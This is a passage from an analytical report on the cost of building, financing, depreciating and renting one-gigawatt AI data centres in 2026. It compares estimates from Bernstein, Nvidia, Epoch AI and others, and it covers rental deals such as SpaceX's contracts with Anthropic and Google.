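Chip generation explains only part of the spread in cost estimates. In Bernstein's October model, moving from GB200 to Rubin adds $3.4 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Bernstein's June and October estimates for the same Rubin systems differ by $9 billion because it changed its assumptions about memory, storage and site costs.

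### Huang's $60 billion and Krishna's $80 billion

Nvidia's figures are harder to convert because the company doesn't define what it means by a gigawatt. On the August 2026 call, its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt had grown from roughly $18 billion with Hopper to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang said the total cost of a gigawatt had risen from about $30 billion five years earlier to $60 billion.

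Kress's $25 billion for Blackwell is consistent with a gigawatt measured as facility power. At Bernstein's October price of $4.13 million each, 5,930 GB200 racks cost $24.5 billion. But Bernstein's Rubin racks come to $26.8 billion, far below Nvidia's $40 billion, which probably includes equipment that many buyers won't want. Kress's list for Vera Rubin included Groq processors, which generate text very quickly at a higher cost, and Huang mentioned up to five kinds of networking. But he also said that "the vast majority" of data centres would simply use the standard Rubin racks, so his $60 billion seems to be the price of a fully equipped site rather than a typical cost.

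Alternatively, Huang may have been counting only the power that the racks draw. Bernstein's June estimate would then convert to $47.3 billion ÷ 0.783, or $60.4 billion, and the two figures would agree. But the same conversion doesn't reconcile the Blackwell figures, because it raises Bernstein's estimate for GB200 racks to $31 billion per gigawatt, well above the $25 billion that Kress gave.

Huang's earlier range of $50–60 billion also seems to describe Rubin, although Nvidia was selling Blackwell when he gave it. He put Nvidia's part at about $35 billion, much more than the company now gives for Blackwell. Stacy Rasgon, Bernstein's lead Nvidia analyst, suspected at the time that the company was looking ahead to more expensive systems.

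Krishna said that it would cost $80 billion at today's prices to "fill up" a one-gigawatt data centre, as Business Chief's *IBM CEO* reports, but he gave no breakdown. He also said that 20–30 gigawatts would cost one company $1.5 trillion, which is inconsistent with $80 billion because it comes to $50–75 billion per gigawatt. A difference in units doesn't fully explain why his figure is higher than Huang's $60 billion. Even if Huang's figure is for facility power, it converts to only $69 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

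A private power plant could add to the cost. Epoch AI's cost model includes substations, fibre cables and land but assumes that the site takes all its power from the grid. A self-powered site needs 1.7–2.2 gigawatts of generators for each gigawatt of IT power. At the cost per gigawatt of the generators and turbines in Bernstein's 2025 estimate, these would cost $3.6–4.6 billion. Generators that run all year would probably cost more than mostly idle backups, but they would have to cost several times that amount to explain the gap between Bernstein's estimates and $80 billion. Land explains even less of the gap, since Bernstein's $4.5 billion covers both the land and the buildings.

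### How much of the price is profit

Nvidia's gross profit, which is what remains after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.9% of revenue in the quarter to 25 October, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). In 2025 Bernstein calculated that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of spending on an AI data centre, or roughly $10 billion of the centre's $35 billion cost.

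A company that designs its own chips should avoid some of this. For Google's TPUs, Bernstein assumes Broadcom earns a 55% margin, compared with 70% for Nvidia. In 2025 it expected custom chips to reduce the total cost of a site by about 19%. The savings are much smaller in its October model, where a gigawatt of Google's seventh-generation TPUs costs $39.0 billion, only 1% less than Rubin. OpenAI's new chip, Jalapeño, is the cheapest in the comparison at $34.6 billion, 12% less than Rubin, and AMD's system costs $35.7 billion.

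The TPUs save so little because a one-gigawatt site holds so many of them. One TPU system costs $2.69 million, little more than a third of the price of a Rubin rack, but it draws only 80 kilowatts. The site can therefore hold 9,783 TPU systems with about 626,000 chips, versus 256,000 Rubin GPUs. At $22,000 each without memory, the TPUs cost $13.8 billion, compared with $14.1 billion for the GPUs. Bernstein warns that its estimates for Google and OpenAI are uncertain because both companies disclose less about their hardware than Nvidia does.

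### A check against money raised for Anthropic

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders have committed $34.5 billion to finance the purchase of just over one gigawatt of Google TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease. Separate project companies have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use, with a combined 1.43 gigawatts of IT power.

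| Data centre | IT power | Debt | Debt per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Abernathy | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| All five | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

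Adding $10.6 billion for the buildings to $34.5 billion for the chips gives about $45 billion per gigawatt. Bernstein's total for TPUs, converted to IT power, is $44.9 billion.

The figures agree partly by luck. "Just over" one gigawatt might mean 1.1, in which case the chips cost $31 billion per gigawatt. It's also unclear whether the gigawatt covers all the IT equipment or only the TPU systems. If it covers only the systems, Bernstein's comparable estimate is $33.6 billion, very close to the amount borrowed. But those systems use only about 90% of a site's IT power, so a full gigawatt of IT power would need $31 billion worth of them, and the total with buildings would be about $42 billion.

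The building loans are the debt most likely to understate the cost. Bernstein's $12.7 billion for everything outside the racks is equivalent to $14.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The loans for River Bend and Meridian Arc come close to that, but those for the other three sites are little more than half as large. Those three sites are unlikely to be that much cheaper to build. Developers normally pay part of the cost with their own money, which doesn't appear in a debt figure, and they may borrow a larger share at some sites than at others. They also contribute land, permits and a power connection, which they may have paid for long before the loan.

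Some omissions work in the other direction. Construction loans often cover interest and fees during construction, which Bernstein's estimate excludes. The lenders have committed the $34.5 billion but pay it out as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so the final cost could still differ.

Even with these gaps, the financing is good evidence against the extreme estimates. If TPU sites cost $80 billion per gigawatt, the debt would cover only a little over half of that, and about $35 billion per gigawatt would have had to come from elsewhere. Epoch AI's estimate of $38.6 billion and Bernstein's of $40–45 billion fit the borrowing much better.

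### Why a gigawatt costs more while computing gets cheaper

A new generation of chips usually raises a rack's price, power draw and performance, but by different amounts. At Bernstein's October prices, a Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack but draws about two-thirds more power, so the price per kilowatt rises by only 9%.

Performance rises much faster than cost. In June Bernstein put the Rubin rack at 2,520 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) and the Blackwell rack at 720, both at 8-bit precision. That is 3.5 times as much computing per rack and 2.1 times as much per kilowatt. Since a gigawatt of facility power costs 8% more to build with Rubin, the cost of a unit of computing falls by almost half.

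The move from the A100 to the H100 followed the same pattern, raising cost per watt by 19% and computing per watt by 81%. Cost per watt rises partly because a buyer with a fixed supply of power can earn more from a chip that does more with it, so Nvidia can charge for part of that gain and still leave the buyer better off. Designers also keep putting more memory and networking into each rack to keep faster processors busy. The building doesn't offset any of this, since a watt of cooling or transformer capacity costs the same whatever the chip does with the electricity.

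Nvidia claims far larger gains than Bernstein calculates. Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation, Grace Blackwell Ultra, and cuts the cost of each token (the unit of text a model reads or writes) by a factor of 35. The two figures can't both apply under the same conditions, because if a megawatt of new equipment costs more than a megawatt of old, the cost per token must fall by a smaller factor than throughput rises. They are probably best cases from different tests, and Bernstein's peak performance figures are a safer guide to the average gain.

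Amodei's calculation uses the same yearly price per gigawatt through 2029, so it matters how fast the cost is rising. An increase of 8% per generation would make little difference to a range as wide as $10–15 billion. Nvidia's figures imply a much larger increase, since its revenue per gigawatt rises by 60% from Blackwell to Rubin. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) lists two more releases due before 2029, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028.

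### What memory prices did in 2026

Memory was the least predictable part of the cost in 2026. By May, flash storage chips cost about eleven times their April 2023 low. In June, Bernstein estimated that a Rubin rack held $3.2 million of memory and storage, compared with about $2 million at older prices. It also expected the price of Rubin's high-bandwidth memory to rise from $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, and Nvidia to pass the increase on to customers. This is why Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million per rack was higher than Morgan Stanley's earlier estimate of about $8 million.

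By October Bernstein had reduced its price for high-bandwidth memory to $30.60 a gigabyte, after hearing less alarming reports from suppliers, and its estimate for the rack to $7.52 million. About $1.06 million of the $1.58 million reduction per rack came from assuming less storage rather than lower component prices. Bernstein had previously allowed for 3.4 petabytes per rack, including 1.2 petabytes in separate equipment. It now assumes 0.58 petabytes inside the rack and leaves out the separate equipment. The price it uses for flash storage went up slightly.

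Cheaper high-bandwidth memory saved only about $390,000 per rack, or $1.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The price of ordinary DRAM rose from $14.85 to $16.45 a gigabyte. A buyer who still wants the separate storage would pay another $1.6 billion per gigawatt at Bernstein's prices, which would raise the firm's Rubin total from $39.5 billion to about $41 billion.

In August, Nvidia's Kress gave investors a gloomier account of memory prices, saying they had risen by more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She expected Nvidia's gross margin to fall from 75% to 71–72% in the quarter that ends in January 2027, then recover to 72–73% over the following year as its own price increases took effect. Nvidia is therefore absorbing part of the higher cost and charging customers for the rest. If its costs stopped rising, a price increase of about 4% would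 raise the margin from 71.5% to 72.5%. That would add about $1 billion to the $26.8 billion that Bernstein estimates for a gigawatt of Rubin racks, and more if memory prices keep rising.

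## From building cost to cost per gigawatt-year

A site that costs $40–60 billion to build runs for years, so its yearly cost depends heavily on how long each part lasts and what interest rate the owner pays. The capital recovery factor accounts for both.

### The capital recovery factor

Suppose an owner borrows an amount *P* at a yearly interest rate *r* and repays it in *n* equal payments of *A*, one at the end of each year. A payment due in one year is worth *A* ÷ (1 + *r*) today, because a lender who invested that smaller sum at the same rate would have *A* a year later. A payment due in two years is worth *A* ÷ (1 + *r*)², and so on. The lender breaks even if all the payments together are worth the loan:

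*P = A ÷ (1 + r) + A ÷ (1 + r)² + … + A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ*

Multiplying both sides by 1 + *r* gives:

*P(1 + r) = A + A ÷ (1 + r) + … + A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹*

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels almost everything on the right and leaves *rP = A − A ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ*. Solving for *A* ÷ *P* gives the share of the original cost that the owner must recover each year:

*capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ)*

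NLR's *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, a US national laboratory's guide to costing power plants, uses the same formula. It sets *r* to the weighted average cost of capital, the average return that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much of the money each provides.

At 9%, the factor is 0.257 for an asset that lasts five years and 0.124 for one that lasts fifteen. An owner who spends $100 on servers with a five-year life has to recover $25.71 a year. In the first year, $9 of that is interest and $16.71 pays down the debt. In the fifth year, only $2.12 is interest, and the rest clears the balance. Spending $100 on a building with a fifteen-year life costs $12.41 a year. The building lasts three times as long as the servers, but its yearly cost is about half of theirs rather than a third, because the owner pays interest for longer.

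For the same reason, interest rates matter more for buildings than for chips. Raising the rate from 9% to 12% adds 8% to the yearly cost of the five-year asset and 18% to that of the fifteen-year one.

### Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI applies this method to a typical site that a US hyperscaler owns and operates, with one gigawatt of IT power. Its factors of 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings are consistent with a rate of about 9% and lives of roughly five and a half years for the equipment and fourteen years for the buildings.

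According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, such a site needs $38 billion of capital and costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers make up 60% of the total yearly cost. The total is $8.5 billion a year, so capital accounts for $7.6 billion of it. If IT equipment makes up *x* billion of the $38 billion, then 0.24*x* + 0.13(38 − *x*) = 7.6, and *x* is about 24. Rounding in the factors could change this result by around $3 billion.

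| Item | Up-front cost | Factor | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $21 billion | 0.24 | $5.1 billion |
| Network equipment | $3 billion | 0.24 | $0.7 billion |
| Building, substations, fibre cables | $14 billion | 0.13 | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | – | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | – | – | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | – | $8.5 billion |

For the servers, Epoch AI divides the site's IT power by the power of one GB200 rack and multiplies the number of racks by a price from SemiAnalysis. It treats the rest of the spending on the computing cluster as networking. The building cost comes from a construction index for the main American markets, with 7–10% added for liquid cooling. Utilities' planning documents supply the size and price of the substations. Land is a small item that doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI charges only the return the owner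 could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. (The table leaves it inside the building line.)

Tax is the least certain of the operating costs. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero because most states exempt data-centre equipment, and it estimates property tax discounts from public reports that are often incomplete. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a separate financial model built for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In that model, losing typical state tax incentives would cost a 100-megawatt American site $338 million over its life cycle, about three-quarters as much as a doubling of the electricity price would.

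Epoch AI's model is based on GB200 systems, which are older and cheaper than Rubin, and on grid power alone. On-site generators would cost $3.6–4.6 billion, or $0.5–0.6 billion a year when multiplied by an annual factor of 0.13, and the owner would buy fuel instead of electricity.

Both limitations make $8.5 billion look low for a site built today. But cost estimates don't always rise with newer hardware. An earlier version of the model, for a 100-megawatt site full of H100 systems, came to the equivalent of $10.8 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI changed the size of the site, the servers and several prices at once, so the fall to $8.5 billion doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

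The yearly cost of a gigawatt depends most on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI calculates that the cost would be about $13 billion if IT equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Because the owner divides the price by the number of years, a one-year change matters more when the equipment's life is short. Before interest, going from four years to three raises the yearly repayment by a third, while going from six to seven lowers it by a seventh.

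### The electricity bill

Epoch AI's estimate of the annual electricity bill is the product of five numbers. One gigawatt of IT power is 1 million kilowatts. A PUE of 1.14 raises the site's maximum draw to 1.14 million kilowatts, and at 71% utilisation the average draw is about 809,000 kilowatts. Over 8,760 hours the site uses 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $591 million at 8.34 cents each.

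Electricity is 7% of the yearly total, so doubling its price would raise the cost of a gigawatt-year by 7%. Running the site at full load all year would raise the cost by only 3%, so idle capacity costs the owner nearly as much as busy capacity.

Young Liu, Foxconn's chairman, put the electricity bill for a one-gigawatt Rubin site much higher in June, at $1.3 billion a year, Mujtaba reports. If the site drew a full gigawatt from the grid all year, it would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which implies a price of 14.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Liu meant a gigawatt of IT power and the PUE was 1.15, the price would be 12.9 cents. Either way, full-load operation explains only part of the difference, and Liu must also have assumed a price at least 50% above Epoch AI's average for American industry.

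Liu also said that hardware depreciation would be six times the power bill, or $7.8 billion a year. Foxconn's 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each cost $32.4 billion, and multiplying that by Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 gives the same $7.8 billion. The other $15 billion of the site's cost would add about $2 billion a year at a factor of 0.13. With electricity and another $0.3 billion for maintenance, staff and taxes, the total is $11.3 billion a year. Electricity is less than 12% of that, even at Liu's price.

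The Carnegie model also suggests that the price of power is a minor consideration. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that their 100-megawatt site is worth about $10 billion over its life cycle. Doubling electricity prices would reduce that value by $441 million, and opening a year late would reduce it by $543 million. On these figures, a developer would gain by paying double for power if that allowed it to open a year sooner. Their model covers a twelve-year life cycle plus a residual value, and their site uses the same GB200 systems as Epoch AI's.

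### The yearly cost at 2026 prices

Dylan Patel's rough price for a one-gigawatt site in 2026 is $50 billion. If $38 billion of that goes on IT equipment and $12 billion on the building and everything else, the yearly cost is:

*(38 × 0.24) + (12 × 0.13) + 0.9 = 9.1 + 1.6 + 0.9 = $11.6 billion*

This is within Amodei's range of $10–15 billion. Other estimates of building cost give similar results, as the table shows. The table uses Epoch AI's factors and $0.9 billion of operating costs for every estimate, with Bernstein's figures converted to IT power.

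| Building cost used | IT equipment | Everything else | Cost per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GB200 | $24 billion | $14 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Bernstein, Rubin, October 2026 | $31 billion | $15 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Round figure of $50 billion | $38 billion | $12 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Bernstein and Foxconn, Rubin, June 2026 | $37 billion | $17 billion | $12.1 billion |
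| Huang, Rubin, August 2026 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $13.1 billion |

The last row uses the $40 billion that Nvidia expects to earn per gigawatt as the cost of the IT equipment. This row is the least comparable with the others because Nvidia didn't say which kind of gigawatt it meant.

The lowest Rubin estimate, based on Bernstein's October figures, is $10.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is inside Amodei's range, or $8.9 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which is below it.

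The annual cost also depends on the owner's cost of capital. Epoch AI uses an average for the computer services industry, but a smaller company with riskier debt would pay more. At 12% instead of 9%, with the same equipment lives, the $50 billion site would cost $12.5 billion a year.

These are all costs to an owner, before any profit. Even so, the range Amodei gave in February is close to the cost of owning a gigawatt of IT power, if the chips last about as long as their owners expect. The next table varies only the life of the IT equipment in the $50 billion site, with interest at 9%.

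| Life of IT equipment | Capital recovery factor | Cost per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.395 | $17.5 billion |
| 4 years | 0.309 | $14.2 billion |
| 5 years | 0.257 | $12.2 billion |
| 6 years | 0.223 | $10.9 billion |
| 7 years | 0.199 | $10.0 billion |

Amodei's range therefore covers lives from four to seven years, but not three.

### Burry's charge and the companies' schedules

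Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, is the best-known critic of the companies' assumptions about depreciation, the share of an asset's price that a company records as an expense each year. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which divides the price by the expected useful life. In an example from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), $1 billion of servers is expensed at $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five. The company spends the same cash either way, but it reports a higher profit with the longer life.

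In November 2025 Burry accused the hyperscalers of inflating their earnings by lengthening the assumed life of their hardware, even though Nvidia releases new products every two to three years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

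A total of that size is easy to reproduce. In the blog post *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, Friedman supposes that hyperscalers buy $600 billion of GPU hardware over a few years and that it lasts three years instead of six, and puts the understatement at $50–60 billion a year. If the companies spread the purchases evenly over three years, the understatement averages $50 billion a year, or $150 billion in all.

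Spending is now higher than in that example. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If two-thirds of that goes to IT equipment, depreciating the equipment over six years instead of three lowers the yearly depreciation on the 2026 purchases by $74 billion.

None of the companies reports a life for GPUs alone. They group them with other servers and network equipment, whose lives Sean compiled from the latest annual reports:

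| Company | Server life | Latest change | Effect the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, some equipment 5 | Some equipment cut from 6 to 5 in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most equipment moved to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated | – |
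| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2023 | $20 million lower expenses in 2023 |

Amazon and Meta changed their depreciation schedules on the same day, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, only a year after lengthening it from five to six. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributes the change to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". That supports part of Burry's argument, though Amazon went back to five years, not three. Deep Quarry, a newsletter on company accounts, reported that Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024.

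Meta's longer schedule raised its 2025 net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. The two companies use their machines differently, which could justify different useful lives. Meta runs its own advertising and recommendation systems on its chips and doesn't rent them out, so it may be able to use old ones for longer than a cloud company whose customers want the newest.

The actual cost of a gigawatt-year depends on how long the chips earn money, not on the accounting schedule. But the dispute does affect the published estimates. Epoch AI bases its assumed server life partly on the hyperscalers' depreciation schedules. If those schedules are too long, they make both its $8.5 billion estimate too low and the companies' reported profits too high.

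### What old chips still earn

By December 2025 the research firm Alpine Macro had rejected the charge, calling fears about chip depreciation overstated, as Fortune (2025) reported. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at a conference on 18 November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

Rajgopal (2026) says in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that Nadella's argument doesn't settle the matter. A chip can still work but earn too little to justify its value in the owner's accounts. It can also have a sensible depreciation schedule and still be a bad investment. Rajgopal considers rents and second-hand prices useful evidence because they don't depend on management's word. If customers pay well for old chips, the chips are still useful.

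Rental prices for 2026 are evidence against a three-year life for AI chips. Some AI labs have agreed to pay $2.40 an hour for H100s, well above the $1.40 or so that Dylan Patel estimates they cost their owners. H100s went on sale in volume in 2023, so if they lasted only three years, the first of them would be worthless by now. The two- to three-year product cycle is weak evidence about useful life, because old chips still work after a new model comes out.

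But H100s are earning those rents in a shortage. Rajgopal warns that the market for used chips is thin and that prices at any one moment can mislead, in a glut as much as in a shortage. A steadier measure is replacement value, the cost of buying the same amount of computing new. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that pace, replacing a three-year-old chip's computing would cost 46% of the chip's original price. Its book value would be 50% of that price on a six-year depreciation schedule and zero on a three-year schedule. By this measure, the six-year schedule is close to right, though it slightly overvalues chips in the early years.

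Replacement value leaves out the space and power that an old chip takes up. In the $50 billion site, the building and operating costs are about $2.5 billion a year, whatever chips are inside. Suppose new chips were plentiful and competition pushed the rent of a new gigawatt down to its full cost of $11.6 billion a year. A gigawatt of old chips would rent for less, in proportion to its computing per watt. Once new chips did 4.7 times as much computing per watt, the rent from the old ones would no longer cover the $2.5 billion, and the owner would do better to replace them.

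How soon that happens depends on how fast chips improve. Computing per watt across the industry has risen about 1.3-fold a year, which would give a life of six years. Rubin does 2.1 times as much computing per kilowatt as GB200, according to Bernstein, and gains of that size every two years would shorten the life to just over four years. Patel describes gains of three to five times per generation in useful output, which would shorten it to two to three years. Burry's pessimism would be justified if the gains Patel describes continued and factories made enough new chips to meet demand. At present there are too few, so even inefficient chips are still in demand.

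The capital recovery factor also leaves out some of the risk, because it is based on equal recovery every year. If a chip's rent fell in line with a 1.3-fold yearly improvement, an owner with a five-year life and a 9% cost of capital would have to recover 39% of the price in the first year and only 14% in the fifth, instead of 26% every year. Five-year fixed-price contracts protect the owner from this decline because the tenant pays the same rent as the chips age, but an owner who rents out chips by the hour has no such protection.

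American accounting rules require a company to write equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to earn is less than its value in the accounts. If the depreciation schedule was too long, a fall in rents could therefore turn several years of understated depreciation into one large charge.

Assuming a useful life of five or six years looks reasonable for the H100s bought in 2023 and 2024, which have been used mostly during a shortage. It is riskier for chips bought in 2026, because their owners paid prices inflated by scarce memory, and the chips will be three years old in 2029, when new memory factories should be open and Nvidia expects to be selling its Feynman chips.

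## What customers pay to rent a gigawatt for a year

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so their yearly cost for it is the rent. A new site costs its owner about $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power. The rent is normally higher because it also includes the owner's margin, compensation for the risk that the tenant stops paying, and any extra the owner can charge during a shortage.

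The owner's cost already includes a profit, a 9% return on capital. To earn 15% on the $50 billion site, the owner has to charge about $13.6 billion a year instead of the $11.6 billion that yields 9%. *美国AI算力租赁有多贵？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports a similar calculation by Goldman Sachs. Goldman found that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX need about $11.6 billion of AI revenue per gigawatt a year to earn 15% on what they invest in 2026 and 2027. To earn 30%, they would need no more than $18.6 billion.

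Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has promised its cloud providers billions of dollars, while its own customers can leave at any time. The risk of default comes from this mismatch.

A lease that SpaceX signed on 1 December shows how an owner can limit such a risk. An entity managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the purchase and repays the rest in 19 equal quarterly installments, plus interest at about 8.28%. For $100 of equipment, SpaceX pays $15 at the start and about $103 over the next four and three-quarter years. The owner never has more than $85 at risk, and recovers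 it in less than the six years over which many companies depreciate their servers.

### From an hourly price to a yearly price

Cloud companies often quote a price per chip per hour. To convert it:

*rent per gigawatt-year = price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours × chips per gigawatt*

In autumn 2026, Deutsche Bank's Edison Yu estimated that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, was renting for nearly $14 an hour in the most expensive SpaceX contracts. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them:

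*$14 × 8,760 × 500,000 = $61.3 billion*

Two kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption. A rack of the similar GB200 system draws about 132 kilowatts for 72 chips, or 1.8 kilowatts each, and network equipment raises that to 2.1. At 2 kilowatts, each additional dollar in the hourly price per chip adds $4.38 billion to the yearly price of a gigawatt.

The annual rent for a gigawatt depends as much on the power per chip as on the hourly price. An H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts by the same ratios, so a gigawatt runs around 820,000 of them. At $2.40 an hour, the top price some labs have paid for H100s, customers would pay $17 billion a year. The total also depends on whether the gigawatt counts all of the facility's power or only the power used by the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.3, a GB300 takes 2.6 kilowatts of facility power, so at $14 an hour a gigawatt of facility power rents for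 $47 billion a year.

The formula also assumes the tenant pays for every hour of the year, whether or not it uses the chips. A tenant that rents by the hour and stops renting at night pays less.

### The usual price and SpaceX's price

By August 2026, the usual price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year was starting to rise, according to Dylan Patel. He expected most capacity to still rent for less than $20 billion at the end of 2027. But he said SpaceX had sold capacity to Anthropic and Google for $25 billion and $40 billion per gigawatt.

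Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a reduced fee in the first two months, according to SpaceX's listing document (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and some of Colossus 2.

Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, according to Quartz (2026). If Anthropic rents only Colossus 1, it pays up to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $7.80 per GPU-hour. At Patel's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt, the same money would rent 600 megawatts, about half of which would have to be in Colossus 2. The actual price per gigawatt depends on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic gets.

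Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* gives the number of GPUs as roughly 110,000. That is about $11.46 per GPU-hour, or $50 billion per gigawatt-year at 2 kilowatts per GPU.

Deutsche Bank also gets $50–51 billion for this contract, while Patel gets $40 billion. Since the fee and the number of GPUs are known, the difference must come from the power assumed per GPU. Patel's figure implies 2.5 kilowatts, about what a GPU needs including cooling, so he may be using facility power.

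In September, SpaceX added an unnamed customer at $1.11 billion a month. That brought its yearly income from renting out computing capacity to $41.1 billion, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). Deutsche Bank estimates that two undisclosed customers pay $60–61 billion per gigawatt, while SpaceX told investors that its two latest contracts were at the high end of $30–50 billion. A different definition of a gigawatt could also explain the gap between these figures.

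SpaceX's total capacity provides a rough check on these prices that doesn't depend on the power per chip. The company had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate capacity on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). If its tenants rented all of that, $41.1 billion would average $24 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX also trains its own Grok models on those machines, so the tenants' share is smaller and the price per gigawatt higher, unless some of the contracts depend on chips it hadn't yet installed.

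SpaceX has begun to receive this money. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in the company's AI segment, which includes Grok and other software, rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. At the full fee, Anthropic pays SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter. That is more than a third of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, but it probably pays for well under a third of Anthropic's computing capacity.

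The table puts the main prices side by side. The last column converts them at 2 kilowatts per chip.

| Rental | Price per gigawatt-year | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Usual range, August 2026 (Patel) | $10–15 billion | $2.30–3.40 |
| IREN, three-year contracts | $20–25 billion | $4.60–5.70 |
| Nebius, long contracts | $20–25 billion | $4.60–5.70 |
| CoreWeave, short contracts | about $40 billion | $9.10 |
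| Nebius, short contracts | $40–50 billion | $9.10–11.40 |
| SpaceX to Google (Deutsche Bank) | $50–51 billion | $11.40–11.60 |
| SpaceX to undisclosed customers (Deutsche Bank) | $60–61 billion | $13.70–13.90 |

IREN, like CoreWeave and Nebius, rents out AI chips. Its $25 billion was still under negotiation in October.

The long contracts in the table are already at or above $20 billion, the price Patel expected most capacity to stay under. He could still be right about most of the market, because much of it runs on contracts from before the shortage or on large deals with hyperscalers. But the companies signing new contracts in autumn 2026 were mostly quoting prices above his usual range.

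### Why finished capacity costs more

Most owners find a tenant before they build. A typical cloud company doesn't have the money for a gigawatt, and lenders won't provide it without a customer. So the company first persuades a lab to sign a contract for several years, then borrows against that contract. Before it signs, the lab has the stronger bargaining position because it can compare offers from several companies, none of which can start building without a signed contract. This competition keeps the price fairly close to the owner's cost.

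SpaceX and Meta can build with their own money and look for a tenant later. By then, a lab that needs more chips right away has few other suppliers, and the owner can use the capacity for its own models if the offers are too low. The lab will pay almost any price below what it earns from the chips, and Patel estimates Anthropic's revenue at more than $50 billion per gigawatt. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta was in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion.

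Goldman Sachs estimates that cloud companies of this kind spend about $42 billion to build a gigawatt. Before operating costs, they recover that in about a year if customers pay $40–50 billion a year in rent, or in about two years if customers pay $20 billion.

High rents may not last. Either side can end most of these contracts, including SpaceX's with Anthropic and Google, on 90 days' notice. Google's deal is worth about $30 billion over its full term, but at any moment Google is committed to paying only about the next $2.8 billion. Sridhar Tayur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that customers could walk away once cheaper capacity became available. Tenants also take a risk, because SpaceX can reclaim the chips if it needs them for Grok. Elon Musk has also said that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune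 (2026) noted in May that it was unclear whether the contract contains such a clause.

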